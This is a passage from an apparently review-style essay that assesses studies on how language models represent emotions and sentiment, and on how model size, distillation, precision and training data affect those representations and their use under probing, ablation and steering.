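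The very low p-value at layer 17 couldn't have revealed this problem, because resampling emotions shows how much a result depends on the choice of emotions but keeps the layer fixed.

Hollowell found that the second and third components together predict the arousal ratings about equally well at every model size, with correlations between .725 and .750 across all six models. In the base models, adding the third component to the second improved the correlation less as size increased, by .225 at 2B, .149 at 9B and .078 at 27B.

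The geometry is easier to see with an approximation. If two components are uncorrelated, their joint correlation $R$ with a set of ratings satisfies

$$R^2=r_2^2+r_3^2$$

where $r_2$ and $r_3$ are their separate correlations. For the 2B base model, $R$ is about .725 and $r_2$ is .499, so $r_3$ would be about .53. For the 27B base model, $R$ is about .746 and $r_2$ is .668, which gives about .33 for $r_3$. The small model seems to divide arousal almost evenly between the two components, while the large one has most of it on the second. Both contain about the same amount of linear information about arousal, but a test that reads only the second component misses more of it in the small model.

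The choice of ratings also affects the size of the increase. At the original layer, the rise in the base models is .059 and .077 with two larger sets of human ratings, less than half of the .168 found with the 45 emotions. Hollowell suggests that future studies measure arousal over a range of layers, using several components chosen in advance, and test the result on emotions left out of the fit. For now, the evidence that larger models represent arousal better is weak.

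### Telling emotions apart

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, found a clearer benefit of size for emotion categorisation. They compared four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with three of Meta's Llama models, using about 400,000 short texts based on Reddit comments. Some were real comments, some were neutral comments that Qwen3-32B had rewritten to express an emotion, and some were new posts it had generated. Qwen3-32B also labelled each text as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral.

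For each model, the researchers trained a probe, a small two-layer neural network, on the final layer's activation at the last token. They also asked the models to name the emotion. Random guessing would be right 14% of the time.

| Model | Asking the model | Probe, base model | Probe, instruction-tuned model with chat formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.0% | 69.1% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62.0% | 73.1% | 75.1% |
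| Qwen3 4B | 76.4% | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.7% | 75.7% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.1% | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.8% | 75.5% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 76.1% | 77.2% |

Scores in both probe columns rose with model size in both families. Among the base models, accuracy rose by 6.7 points from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, and by 2.7 points from the smallest Llama model to the largest. These are modest gains for models with 8 to 13 times as many parameters. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, already scored almost five times the chance level.

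Some of the gain may have causes other than better representations. Qwen3-32B made the labels, so a high score means agreement with that model's labels, and the larger Qwen3 models may agree more simply because they resemble it more. This could help explain why the Qwen3 scores rose more than the Llama scores. Larger models also usually have a wider residual stream, which gives the probe more inputs and more weights to fit. A control task with arbitrary labels would show how much this extra width raises the scores.

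Comparing models at their final layers can underestimate how much a smaller model represents. All the probes in the table use the final layer, but Zhang and Zhong also tested other depths in two of the models. In Llama 3.2 3B, a probe halfway through the network reached 77.6%, higher than any of the final-layer probes for Llama 3.1 8B.

Zhang and Zhong also plot clusters for different emotions, which become tighter as models grow. The plots are based on the probe's seven output probabilities, not directly on the model's activations. A more accurate and confident probe produces tighter clusters in such a plot whatever the activations look like, so the plots add little to the accuracy figures.

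Hollowell found no such benefit in a related test on Gemma 2, which assigned each story to whichever of the 171 emotions had the nearest average activation. From 2B to 27B, accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points in the base models and fell by 0.3 points in the tuned ones. The emotions in these stories were much easier to identify than those in the Reddit texts, even though there were 171 to choose from rather than seven. Each story was a full paragraph about one emotion, and Hollowell averaged the activations over most of its tokens. The word-count baseline showed that distinctive words alone are usually enough to match sets of these stories by emotion. The Reddit texts were mostly short, with a median length of 12 to 27 words depending on the emotion, and the probe read only one token. To do well on the Reddit test, a model has to carry the emotion forward to the end of the text.

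The two results are therefore compatible. Averaging over a long, clearly emotional story may make the task easy enough for a 2B model, while using only the last token of a short comment leaves room for larger models to do better. But the studies also differ in model families, labels and type of probe. Running both kinds of text through the same models, with both averaged and last-token activations, would show which of these differences matters.

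### What a model's answers can show about its size

In Zhang and Zhong's table, accuracy depends much more on model size when the model is asked for the emotion than when a probe predicts it from the activations. Qwen3 0.6B answered correctly in 51% of cases, while the probe on its tuned version reached 72%. At 8B, the gap was less than two points. The small model's activations evidently contain information about emotion that its answers don't reliably reflect, perhaps because it has trouble following the instructions or choosing among the labels.

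This gap affects how to read *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Representations in Large Language Models*, a workshop paper that includes a far larger model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The researchers analysed how emotions depend on one another in models' output probabilities. For example, suppose a model almost always considers "joy" likely when it considers "optimism" likely, but often considers "joy" likely without "optimism". Optimism could then be placed under joy as a more specific emotion. The researchers found that larger models produce more complex hierarchies, and that models that predicted the other side's emotions more accurately did better in simulated negotiations.

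If a model's outputs consistently distinguish optimism from other kinds of joy, the model must encode that distinction internally. A detailed output hierarchy is therefore evidence of detailed internal information, although it doesn't show where that information is or whether it forms a linear direction. A simple output hierarchy is much weaker evidence that the internal information is simple. Qwen3 0.6B represents more about emotion than it expresses in its answers, so other small models with simple output hierarchies might also have more detailed internal ones. The finding supports the claim that larger models express finer emotional distinctions, but it can't establish that small models don't encode them.

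### Detecting a single state

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) tested a wider range of model sizes than any other study here that examines activations. They looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 open models from five families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They count grief, humiliation and being forced to act against one's values as pain, along with physical pain.

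The main dataset has 200 sentences in ten categories, five painful and five not. Each non-painful category shares something with pain, such as threat, anger or bodily sensation, so that a general signal for unpleasantness won't be enough to tell the two groups apart. The researchers wrote one version in natural language and another from a rigid template, in which only one or two words change between categories. They added "I feel:" to each sentence and read the activation at the last token. They then extracted the pain direction much as Anthropic extracted its emotion vectors, using the non-painful sentences as the baseline.

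The score is AUC, the same measure as Keeman's AUROC. On sentences not used to compute the direction, AUC ranged from .91 to 1.00 for the natural version and from .85 to .94 for the template version. Tagliabue and colleagues report that performance was largely independent of model size and that base models did about as well as tuned ones.

Scores on the natural version were close to 1, which left little room to improve and could hide a benefit of size. That explanation works less well for the template version, where no score exceeded .94. The researchers also chose the best layer for each model by testing on held-out sentences, which avoids the rounding problem in the arousal results.

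They also checked whether the direction responds to pain or only to injury, using sentences that describe an injury but state that the person feels nothing. In every model, these sentences scored below the painful ones but above the ordinary controls. Even in the 2B models, then, stating that there was no pain reduced the effect of the injury but did not fully cancel it.

Recognising pain needs only one direction, so it is more like detecting affect than telling seven or more emotions apart. Keeman found that affect detection was perfect at about a billion parameters.

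### The arrangement of emotions across models

Models with equally good valence axes could still arrange other emotions differently. For example, guilt might be closer to fear in one model and closer to sadness in another. Hollowell checked this in Gemma 2 by calculating the cosine similarity of every pair of the 171 emotion vectors in each model and comparing the results between models. Agreement between sizes was always above .99, where 1 means identical. Comparisons of a model with itself, using resampled stories, almost always scored at least .9976, so the differences between sizes are real but very small.

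Jeong's study extends the comparison to different model families. It ranks every pair of 21 emotions by similarity within each model, then correlates the rankings between models. Without Gemma 3 1B, the correlations between instruction-tuned models ranged from .74 to .92, averaging .83. These figures aren't comparable with Hollowell's because the two studies used different texts, emotions and formulas.

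The data show little sign that pairs of larger models agree more, although Huh and colleagues' hypothesis suggests that models converge as they get larger. Among the tuned models, the three pairs with both members under 4 billion parameters had an average correlation of .825, compared with .838 for the seven pairs that included a 7B or 8B model. Removing the pair of Llama models, which share a lineage, lowers the second average to about .825 too. This is a weak test of whether large models agree with one another, because most of the seven pairs combine a large model with a small one.

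The base version of Gemma 3 1B had an emotion geometry almost unrelated to that of any other model. Something specific to that model, or to the 16-bit number format in which Jeong ran it, is a more likely cause than a size threshold at about a billion parameters. The tuned version has the same number of parameters, yet its emotion geometry correlated at .53 to .63 with those of the five tuned models from other families. Zhang and Zhong's probes also work well on Qwen3 0.6B, which is smaller still. The 16-bit format made the Gemma base model's deeper layers numerically unstable, and Jeong recommends repeating the analysis in a format that can handle larger values.

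The trend Jeong describes across model sizes also looks weaker within a single model family. The average similarity between unrelated neutral sentences falls from over .80 in the 1.5B and 1.7B models to about .5 in Mistral 7B, but it is nearly the same in the base versions of Llama 3.2 3B (.65) and Llama 3.1 8B (.64). This measure also provides little direct evidence about emotion, because the method subtracts whatever all the emotions share before comparing them.

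The other part of Jeong's gradient is the spread of distances between emotion vectors, which may have the same cause as Hollowell's variance result. For vectors scaled to the same length, the average squared cosine similarity is roughly one divided by the participation ratio. If larger models represent emotion along more directions, the cosines move closer to zero and the distances vary less. A smaller spread would then mean that emotions occupy more directions, not necessarily that they are harder to tell apart.

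### How method and precision can imitate size

Jeong also measured how much the arrangement of emotions changes when different methods are used on the same model. The main method, called comprehension, gives the model a fixed set of passages to read. In the generation method, the researcher records the model's activations while it writes emotional stories. The arrangements from the two methods correlated at only .09 in Mistral 7B Instruct and .36 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

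Numerical precision also mattered. Researchers often store a model's parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 to save memory. Jeong repeated the generation method at both precisions with the other settings unchanged. The arrangements at the two precisions correlated at .22 in Mistral and .53 in Llama. Under the comprehension method, the arrangements in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct correlated at .92. Changing one model's precision therefore appears to have changed the arrangement more than switching to a much smaller model from the same family. Some of that effect probably comes from the text, because a model at lower precision may write different stories.

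The effects of numerical precision can be mistaken for the effects of size, because large models are more likely to be run at lower precision to fit in memory. In an earlier study, Jeong used 8 bits for the two largest models and 16 bits for the smaller ones, so any difference between the groups could have come from size or precision. The newer study uses 16 bits for all twelve models.

Settings within the generation method, such as the number of stories and the layer, seemed to matter even more. Changing eight of them at once reduced the correlation to .02 in Mistral and .03 in Llama. These two figures may be unreliable because Jeong describes one side of the comparison as 8-bit in one place and 16-bit in another. Even without them, the other results show that differences between published studies can't be attributed to model size unless the methods match.

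### What distillation may hide

The 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models learned by distillation, unlike the 27B model, and this complicates any conclusion about size. In ordinary training, the model receives one correct answer at each position, which is the token that actually comes next. In distillation, it learns from the larger model's probabilities for every possible token. For a context $x$ and next token $w^*$, the quantities that training reduces are

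$$L_{\text{text}}=-\log P_{\text{small}}(w^*\mid x),\qquad L_{\text{distil}}=-\sum_{w}P_{\text{large}}(w\mid x)\,\log P_{\text{small}}(w\mid x)$$

Suppose a story contains the words "When the phone rang at three in the morning, she" and the next word is "froze". Ordinary training teaches a small model only that "froze" came next in this story. In distillation, the small model learns to match a larger model's probabilities, which might be 30% for "froze", 20% for "jumped" and 1% for "smiled". It therefore also learns that jumping is a likely reaction and smiling an unlikely one. A small model may acquire emotional distinctions this way that it would have learned more slowly from text alone, or not at all.

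The sharpest difference Hollowell found between model sizes was in how early the word for an emotion becomes readable from its vector, and it coincides with this change in training. In the 27B models, the word becomes readable only at half depth. The median emotion word in those models started near rank 128,000, which is what chance would give, while in the 2B and 9B models it already ranked between about 3,700 and 5,100 after the first layer. The overall arrangement of the emotions also settled later in the 27B models, at half depth, compared with 21% to 27% of the way through the smaller ones.

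The 27B models seem to process emotion in more distinct phases than the smaller models, but this difference could come from distillation, size or the way Hollowell's readout treats the early layers of the 27B models. The 9B model is almost as deep as the 27B one, yet it behaves like the 2B model, which was trained with the same method. The difference also doesn't show that the early layers lack emotional information, since even the 27B embedding tables contain valence.

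Distillation affects the pain results too. The only models smaller than 7B that Tagliabue and colleagues tested were the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. Below 7B, their conclusion that the pain direction does not require a large model therefore depends on a distilled model. Hollowell recommends repeating the Gemma 2 comparison in a family whose developers used the same training method at every size.

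### Which versions of the capacity hypothesis survive

Distillation doesn't add parameters, so a valence axis in a distilled 2B model shows that 2 billion parameters are enough to hold one. They are also enough for arousal, provided that the test allows arousal to lie across two components. The distilled models don't show whether a model of that size would form the same structure from ordinary text.

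Any size threshold for emotion categorisation would have to be even lower, since the base version of Qwen3 0.6B supports 69% accuracy on seven classes, although those texts probably contain many emotion words. The evidence fits a gradual effect of size better than a threshold. Zhang and Zhong's probes improve with model size in both families, and Keeman found that larger models lose less accuracy when the keywords are missing. Extra capacity may well help with harder texts, but none of these comparisons separates its effect from other differences in training.

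Almost no research has tested whether a model must be large to track which character feels which emotion. The studies that compare model sizes use texts with one dominant emotion or one person in pain, so a model can pass without this ability. The ability could still appear only above a certain size within the tested range.

Every ability discussed here could also have a threshold below 0.6 billion parameters. In Zhang and Zhong's base Qwen3 models, accuracy rose by 4.1 points from 0.6B to 1.7B, but by only 2.6 points from 1.7B to 8B, even though the second increase in size was larger. Two comparisons within one model family are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, size will have its largest effects on emotion categorisation in models smaller than any these studies examined.

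## Whether small models use their emotion representations

GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, about a fifth as many as the smallest model in Zhang and Zhong's comparison. One direction in GPT-2 Small's activations still separates frightening scenes from peaceful ones, but that doesn't show that the model uses the difference when it predicts the next word.

### Why a successful probe doesn't show use

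The residual stream carries a lot of information that later layers may never use. For example, the embedding of "funeral" adds information about unpleasantness, which a probe can find many layers later even if it has had no effect on the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) makes this point about probes in general. A probe's success shows that a researcher can extract the information, but it is no evidence for or against the model using it.

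*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found such a mismatch in GPT-2 for linguistic properties. The researchers removed the attention heads that mattered most for each property, then measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting ordinary text. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.) A probe's accuracy on a property poorly predicted how much worse GPT-2 became when that property's heads were removed. The removed heads may also have carried other information, so this is a rough measure of a property's importance.

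*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) reports that probes on LLaMA models identified sentiment (how positive or negative a text is) up to 14% more accurately than asking the models directly. Zhang and Zhong found a similar gap for emotion. The models could still have used the extra information to predict other text, so this gap doesn't show that the information was unused.

### Removing a direction and adding to it

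Researchers test for use by changing the activations, either by steering or by ablation, in which they remove a direction while the model runs. Suppose that a later part of the model computes the score of a possible next word, such as "nervous", as the dot product $r\cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation and $r$ is fixed. If $v$ is an emotion vector of length 1, the two interventions change that score by

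$$\Delta_{\text{remove}}=-(h\cdot v)(r\cdot v),\qquad \Delta_{\text{add}}=\alpha\,(r\cdot v)$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A probe needs only $h\cdot v$ to vary with the emotion. If $r\cdot v$ is zero, the probe can be perfect while both interventions leave the score unchanged.

In these formulas, if $h\cdot v=2$ and $r\cdot v=0.5$, ablating the direction lowers the score by 1, while steering at a strength of 10 raises it by 5. Steering can therefore have a large effect even when the direction is almost inactive in ordinary text. It tests whether the model can respond to the direction, while ablation comes closer to testing whether the model relies on it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly distinguishes removing information from patching it in, which tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

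*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) breaks a removal test into four checks. The model must contain the information, perform worse when researchers remove it, decline more than it does when they remove the same amount of random information, and recover when they put the original information back. Even with these checks, if removing the emotion information has no effect, that doesn't prove the model ignores the emotion. The same information may lie along other directions, or later layers may compensate for the loss. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2026) found that a straight line only approximates sentiment, so removing one direction may leave some of it behind.

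A weak model can fail a steering test for reasons unrelated to emotion. The formula for adding a steering vector holds only for small additions. A large one moves the activations outside the range that the later layers handled in training, and the output degrades. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025), performance on general knowledge tests fell sharply as steering got stronger, with every steering method tested. The problem is worse when a model generates text freely, because each odd word becomes part of the input for the next one. Small base models also often fall into loops even without steering.

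Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the probabilities of two next words, such as "excited" and "nervous", instead of having the model write a paragraph. This doesn't help if the model already chooses between the two words at random, because removing the emotion direction then can't make it less accurate.

### Sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of whether small models use their emotion representations. It covers GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The lower figure seems to exclude the embedding table, since GPT-2 Small has about 85 million parameters without it.

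The researchers extracted a sentiment direction from short template reviews that called a film, for example, "incredible" or "horrible". Five extraction methods gave similar directions in GPT-2 Small, with cosine similarities of .73 to .99. The direction reflected negation as well as the valence of individual words. In 27 examples of negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the sentiment reading at the negated word changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the extraction method.

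The main ablation used real film reviews and Pythia 2.8B. It included only reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer cut accuracy to 62%. Guessing would get 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. This shows that Pythia 2.8B depends on the sentiment direction when it classifies reviews.

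Almost half of the loss in accuracy came from commas. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction only at commas, accuracy fell by 18 points, or 36% of the model's advantage over chance. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so earlier layers must have gathered sentiment there from the surrounding words, a process they call summarisation.

They found the same thing in stories where, for example, John hates parties, Mary loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The model has to continue a sentence about how John feels, and the score is its preference for "excited" over "nervous". Swapping only what the model had stored at the commas changed the score by 37%, about as much as swapping the phrases before them (38%). In a version with full stops, the effect of swapping the punctuation rose from 0.29 to 1.15 times that of swapping the phrases when 22 tokens of irrelevant text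 were added between the phrases and the sentence to be continued.

These stories require a model to keep track of the characters, because the right answer depends on which person the last sentence names. Tigges and colleagues say that Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model that could do the task, and it was also the largest they used. This is some evidence that using emotion in this way takes more capacity than classifying a review. However, the task has several parts, and without results from the smaller models, we can't tell which part they failed. A smaller model might, for example, remember that John hates parties but fail to infer that a gala would make him nervous.

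GPT-2 Small also uses sentiment, at least on the template reviews. The researchers identified nine attention heads that are mostly responsible for this. In these heads, they swapped the activations at the adjective and verb for those from a review of the opposite sentiment. Swapping the full activations reversed the model's prediction in 97% of cases, and swapping only the sentiment direction reversed it in 58%. So a model with 124 million parameters can use sentiment when the words state it plainly.

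The size of these effects depends on how researchers find the direction. The most effective method trained the direction specifically to change the output, and swapping along it reversed 53.5% of Pythia 1.4B's predictions on real reviews. A direction computed as the difference between two averages, which is closer to how researchers extract emotion vectors, reversed only 17.4%. A random direction reversed 0.6%. This difference between methods may partly explain why Khan and colleagues found a much smaller loss when they removed emotion directions from Qwen2.5 models.

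Later work suggests that summarisation at punctuation varies a lot between models. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) set activations to zero either at full stops and question marks or everywhere else. Activations at these marks were necessary and sufficient for correct answers in five of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model, and no layers in a Gemma model. The questions tested logic rather than sentiment, and the researchers had fine-tuned the models on them, so the results may not carry over to emotion. If they do, a study that reads or removes emotion only at punctuation will underestimate the role of emotion representations in some models.

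### Emotion vectors in nine small models

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) went beyond sentiment. It studied vectors for 20 emotions and steered nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. It also compared two ways of extracting the vectors, on a partly different set of models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the generation method, the model writes ten stories for each emotion and the researcher reads the activation halfway through each story. In the comprehension method, the model processes three ready-made passages for each emotion and the researcher reads the activation at the last token.

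Jeong scored each method by the average cosine similarity between the 20 vectors, with lower values meaning better separation. Generation separated the vectors better in all seven models where Jeong could compare the two methods, by .035 to .308. Larger models did not score better. SmolLM2 1.7B scored .357 and Mistral 7B scored .442, though numerical precision also differed between small and large models.

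Opposite emotions, such as happy and sad, did not have a negative cosine similarity in any model. Jeong concludes that Anthropic's method doesn't produce a space organised by valence in small models, perhaps because they lack the capacity. But Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, while Anthropic subtracted the average over all emotions. In the first section's invented example, joy averaged (9, 5), sadness averaged (3, 3) and the mean of all three emotions was (5, 5). Subtracting (5, 5) gives joy and sadness a cosine similarity of −.71. If neutral text averages (1, 1), subtracting that instead gives .95 from the same activations. Subtracting the average over all emotions makes the vectors sum to zero, so the average dot product between different emotions must be negative. Jeong's positive values are therefore no evidence of a capacity threshold, and Hollowell found a clear valence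 axis in Gemma 2 2B with Anthropic's subtraction.

The paper reports an effect size of d = −107.5 between the two extraction methods on one model, SmolLM2 1.7B Instruct. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and 0.8 usually counts as large. This d does not compare emotional with neutral text, or small models with large ones.

To get the spread, Jeong recomputed the separation score repeatedly, leaving out one story or passage each time. This gave ten generation scores averaging .337 and three comprehension scores averaging .653, with a spread of about .003 in both sets. The spread is tiny because any two generation scores are computed from mostly the same stories. If two groups of ten people differ in average height by 10 cm, with a spread of 7 cm within each group, the effect size is about 1.4. Replacing each person's height with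 the average of the other nine shrinks the spread to 0.8 cm and raises the effect size to about 13, even though the heights themselves are the same.

The p-value of .007 is also less informative than it looks. It is the lowest value the test can give when comparing ten scores with three, and the test assumes the scores are independent, but they aren't. The two methods probably give different separation scores, since the gap appears in seven models. But the reason for the gap is unclear, because the methods differ in who wrote the text, how many texts there were and which token Jeong read.

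### Three kinds of response to steering

Jeong tested steering by adding each vector at every layer, scaled to the size of the model's activations. The activation along the target emotion rose in all nine models, but this is almost guaranteed, since adding a vector increases the activation along it. A separate emotion classifier gives better evidence, detecting the expected shift in the generated text in 37 of 40 cases. When GPT-2 was steered from an aggressive text towards calm, raising the strength from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the classifier's probability of anger from .945 to .041. Jeong reports no comparison with random vectors, so the results reach the sixth grade of evidence in the earlier list but not the seventh.

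Jeong also measured the text's perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts it. The table shows perplexity at strengths of 0.005 and 0.05, with Jeong's name for each type of response. "Surgical" means the text stays coherent, "repetitive" means it repeats words, and "explosive" means it becomes incoherent.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
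| GPT-2 Small (124M) | 29.8 → 52.1 | not applicable | Surgical |
| Gemma 3 1B | 39.8 → 25.1 | 60.5 → 19.6 | Repetitive |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78.8 → 958.8 | 40.8 → 958.8 | Explosive |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.8 → 5.0 | 47.5 → 41.4 | Surgical |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9 → 1,869.8 | 28.7 → 1,252.9 | Explosive |

The smallest model stayed coherent and the largest became incoherent, so fluency under steering does not simply increase with size. Each model family appears at only one size, so the data can't support Jeong's conclusion that architecture matters rather than scale. Depth may also have an effect. Steering adds the vector at every layer, which is 12 times in GPT-2 Small and 26 times in Gemma 2 2B, so the same nominal strength can produce a larger total change in a deeper model.

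Perplexity doesn't separate the three responses cleanly either. Repeated words are easy to predict, so repetitive text scores low. The base version of Gemma 2 2B fell to 5.0, lower than either Gemma 3 model, yet Jeong labels its response surgical, so the labels must rest partly on reading the text. Both Qwen models have the same value, 958.8, which is odd and could be a copying error.

A small independent study of Gemma 3 1B, the repetitive model, reports cleaner control. It used a sparse autoencoder trained on 24 generated stories about 12 emotions. The features it counted as exclusive to one emotion did not overlap between emotions, but this is true by definition. Across all features, the emotions had cosine similarities of at least .95. The study also found components resembling valence and arousal, steered along them, and measured the effect as movement along the same directions. Like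 Jeong's activation scores, this measure gives little evidence of whether the text changed in the right way.

### A fear direction in GPT-2

Another small independent experiment, from April 2026, found a representation of fear in GPT-2 Small but did not find that the model uses it. The experimenter wrote 40 pairs of prompts, each with a frightening scene and a calm one, and used no emotion words. One pair contrasts being alone in a parking garage at midnight with being alone in a living room at sunset. The experimenter set ten pairs aside for testing and defined the fear direction as the difference between the model's average activations for the two kinds of scene.

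The direction separated fear from calm at all twelve layers, with effect sizes of 1.50 to 1.86 and no overlap on the test pairs. Two groups of ten normally distributed scores would typically need an effect size of about 3 to avoid overlapping, so the scores were probably skewed or the two results came from different sets of prompts.

Separation beginning at the first layer could mean that GPT-2 represents fear very early, but it could equally reflect differences in wording. Even without the word "afraid," one side has "midnight" and "garage" while the other has "sunset" and "living room." Hollowell found valence in embedding tables before any layer had run, so the first layer may only be passing on information already in the word embeddings. Separation peaked at layer 7, which might show that later layers add something, but with so few pairs the rise could be noise.

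A better test would use pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order. "That night, Anna left the house before the fire started" is much less frightening than "That night, the fire started before Anna left the house," but the average of their embedding-table entries is identical. If a fear direction separated many such pairs only after several layers, those layers would have to be combining the words into a representation of the situation.

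The experimenter then steered GPT-2 at layer 7 while it answered a question about whether to admit to reading a roommate's private messages. At a strength of 5, the answer stayed on topic but drifted towards a story of romantic betrayal. At 10, the model repeated that it was confused, and at 15 it repeated that it was angry. Steering away from fear immediately made the text incoherent.

The experimenter calls this evidence thin because it comes from one model, one prompt and one series of steering strengths. GPT-2 also invents stories and falls into loops under many kinds of disturbance, so the change from confusion to anger may be unrelated to fear. The frightening scenes may also share features other than fear, such as threat or high arousal. The experimenter tentatively suggests that small models have the direction but are too fragile to use it coherently when steered along it.

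The collapse doesn't show that GPT-2 is too small for steering. When Tigges and colleagues added a negative sentiment direction to the same model, its film reviews gradually became more negative but kept some coherence. Jeong's steered GPT-2 also stayed fairly fluent. Giving moral advice is harder for a 2019 base model than finishing a film review, and the steering strengths in the three experiments are not on the same scale.

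### What the extra capacity might be for

Larger models may tolerate more steering. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3 models towards traits such as honesty and power-seeking. The intended behaviour increased with steering strength up to 2 in the 8B model and 6 in the 70B model, and the smaller model's text lost coherence much faster. But at a strength of 2, with vectors made from at least five examples, the 70B model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 7% to 14%, while the 8B model's rose slightly. The evidence that the larger model stays more coherent also comes from only two models, both far larger than GPT-2.

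If small models lack the capacity to stay fluent when steering changes their activations, a steering test will make them look as though they don't use their emotion representations. Representing emotion seems to need much less capacity. GPT-2 Small has a valence direction and uses it on simple reviews, so any size threshold for having or using one must be below 124 million parameters, at least for a model trained on as much text as GPT-2.

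Working out what a particular character feels is the use most likely to need more capacity, because only Pythia 2.8B could complete the stories about parties. Smaller models may fail to store each character's attitude, or they may store it but fail to draw the inference. Finding out which would require a probe at the commas.

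## How the amount, breadth and content of training data matter

Training corpora differ in how much text they contain, how many kinds of text, and how much of it is emotional. Developers of public models usually increase all three at once, so the most useful studies trained on an unusual corpus, deliberately changed the mixture, or tested copies of a model saved during training. Most of these studies examined sentiment, toxicity, character traits, facts or grammar rather than emotion vectors, and their results apply to emotion only if a model learns it in a similar way.

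### A sentiment unit learned from product reviews

The best-known result from a narrow corpus slightly predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, which in English is usually the next character. A recurrent network processes a text in order and keeps a single running summary of it, whereas a transformer keeps a separate residual stream for each token. This network had one layer, and its summary consisted of 4,096 numbers called units.

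The corpus contained over 82 million reviews, totaling 38 billion bytes, or roughly 7 billion words at five or six bytes per word. The network had about 82 million parameters, fewer than GPT-2 Small.

The training used no sentiment labels. Afterwards, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the units, with a penalty that favours using few of them, and found one unit that closely tracked sentiment. They then classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative by whether this unit's value at the end of each review was above or below a threshold, and 92.30% of the classifications were correct. A classifier that used all 4,096 units did only slightly better, at 92.88%.

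Fixing the unit at 1 also made the network generate favourable reviews, and fixing it at −1 made it generate unfavourable ones. Some of the unfavourable reviews contained positive sentences, perhaps because the corpus had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The researchers illustrate the effect with samples and don't compare it with the effect of fixing other units.

They also tested the network on text less like its training data. The table compares its percentage accuracy with that of skip-thought, an earlier sentence encoder trained on books.

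| Test | Network trained on reviews | Skip-thought, trained on books |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences from film reviews | 86.9 | 79.5 |
| Sentiment of sentences from product reviews | 91.4 | 83.1 |
| Polarity of opinions in news text | 88.5 | 89.3 |

The review network scored 7 to 8 points higher than the other system on reviews but slightly lower on news text. The two systems also differ in design and training objective, so the training text may not fully explain these results.

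The network had some difficulty even with a different kind of review. On Yelp reviews of local businesses, its accuracy nearly stopped improving after about ten labelled examples. It ended at 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases. Radford and colleagues suggest that the network had learned little about hospitality or atmosphere from product reviews. They also note that it seemed to focus on the last few sentences of long reviews, a problem unrelated to the breadth of its training data.

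They conclude that representations depend heavily on the training text, and that it is unrealistic to expect a model trained on books, mostly romance and fantasy, to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. They recommend training on a wider mix of text.

### Sentiment in a model trained on books

GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, is a transformer with 117 million parameters trained on a collection of books. In *Sparse & one-bit sentiment steering vectors for GPT-1*, Keloth (2026) extracted a sentiment vector from each of the model's 12 layers. Each vector is the difference between the average activations at the full stop of 200 positive and 200 negative template sentences.

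The full stop carried almost no information about sentiment in the first six layers, but a linear readout could recover sentiment from it from the seventh layer on. A full stop has the same token embedding whatever sentence it ends, so the layers must have brought this information there from earlier words, as Tigges and colleagues found for commas in Pythia. The early layers may still represent sentiment at the positive and negative words, where Keloth did not measure it.

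Steering with the vectors changed the sentiment of the text GPT-1 wrote after 24 neutral prompts. Sentiment was less concentrated than in the recurrent network. Keeping only the 12 strongest of a vector's 768 coordinates preserved 29% to 47% of the steering effect, and keeping 96 preserved 54% to 72%. Keloth measured the effect with VADER, which scores text from a word list, so a higher score may mean only that the text contained more pleasant words.

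GPT-1 therefore has a usable sentiment direction, although its training data was books rather than reviews. This is compatible with the warning from Radford and colleagues, because they were concerned with the exact sentiment of real reviews, and short template sentences are a much easier test.

### What these narrow corpora show about breadth

These two models make it unlikely that a sentiment direction requires training on the whole range of web text. Both corpora were narrow in genre but varied in other ways. The Amazon reviews covered a huge range of products and came from many reviewers, and the books had many characters and plots. A defender of the diversity hypothesis could argue that this variety was enough to produce the direction.

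Both corpora also contained plenty of emotional text. Reviews are written to express approval or disapproval, and Radford and colleagues suggest that this made sentiment especially useful for predicting the rest of the review. Fiction is full of characters' feelings. The results therefore fit the exposure hypothesis at least as well as they count against the diversity hypothesis, and they can't show what happens when a model is trained on little emotional text.

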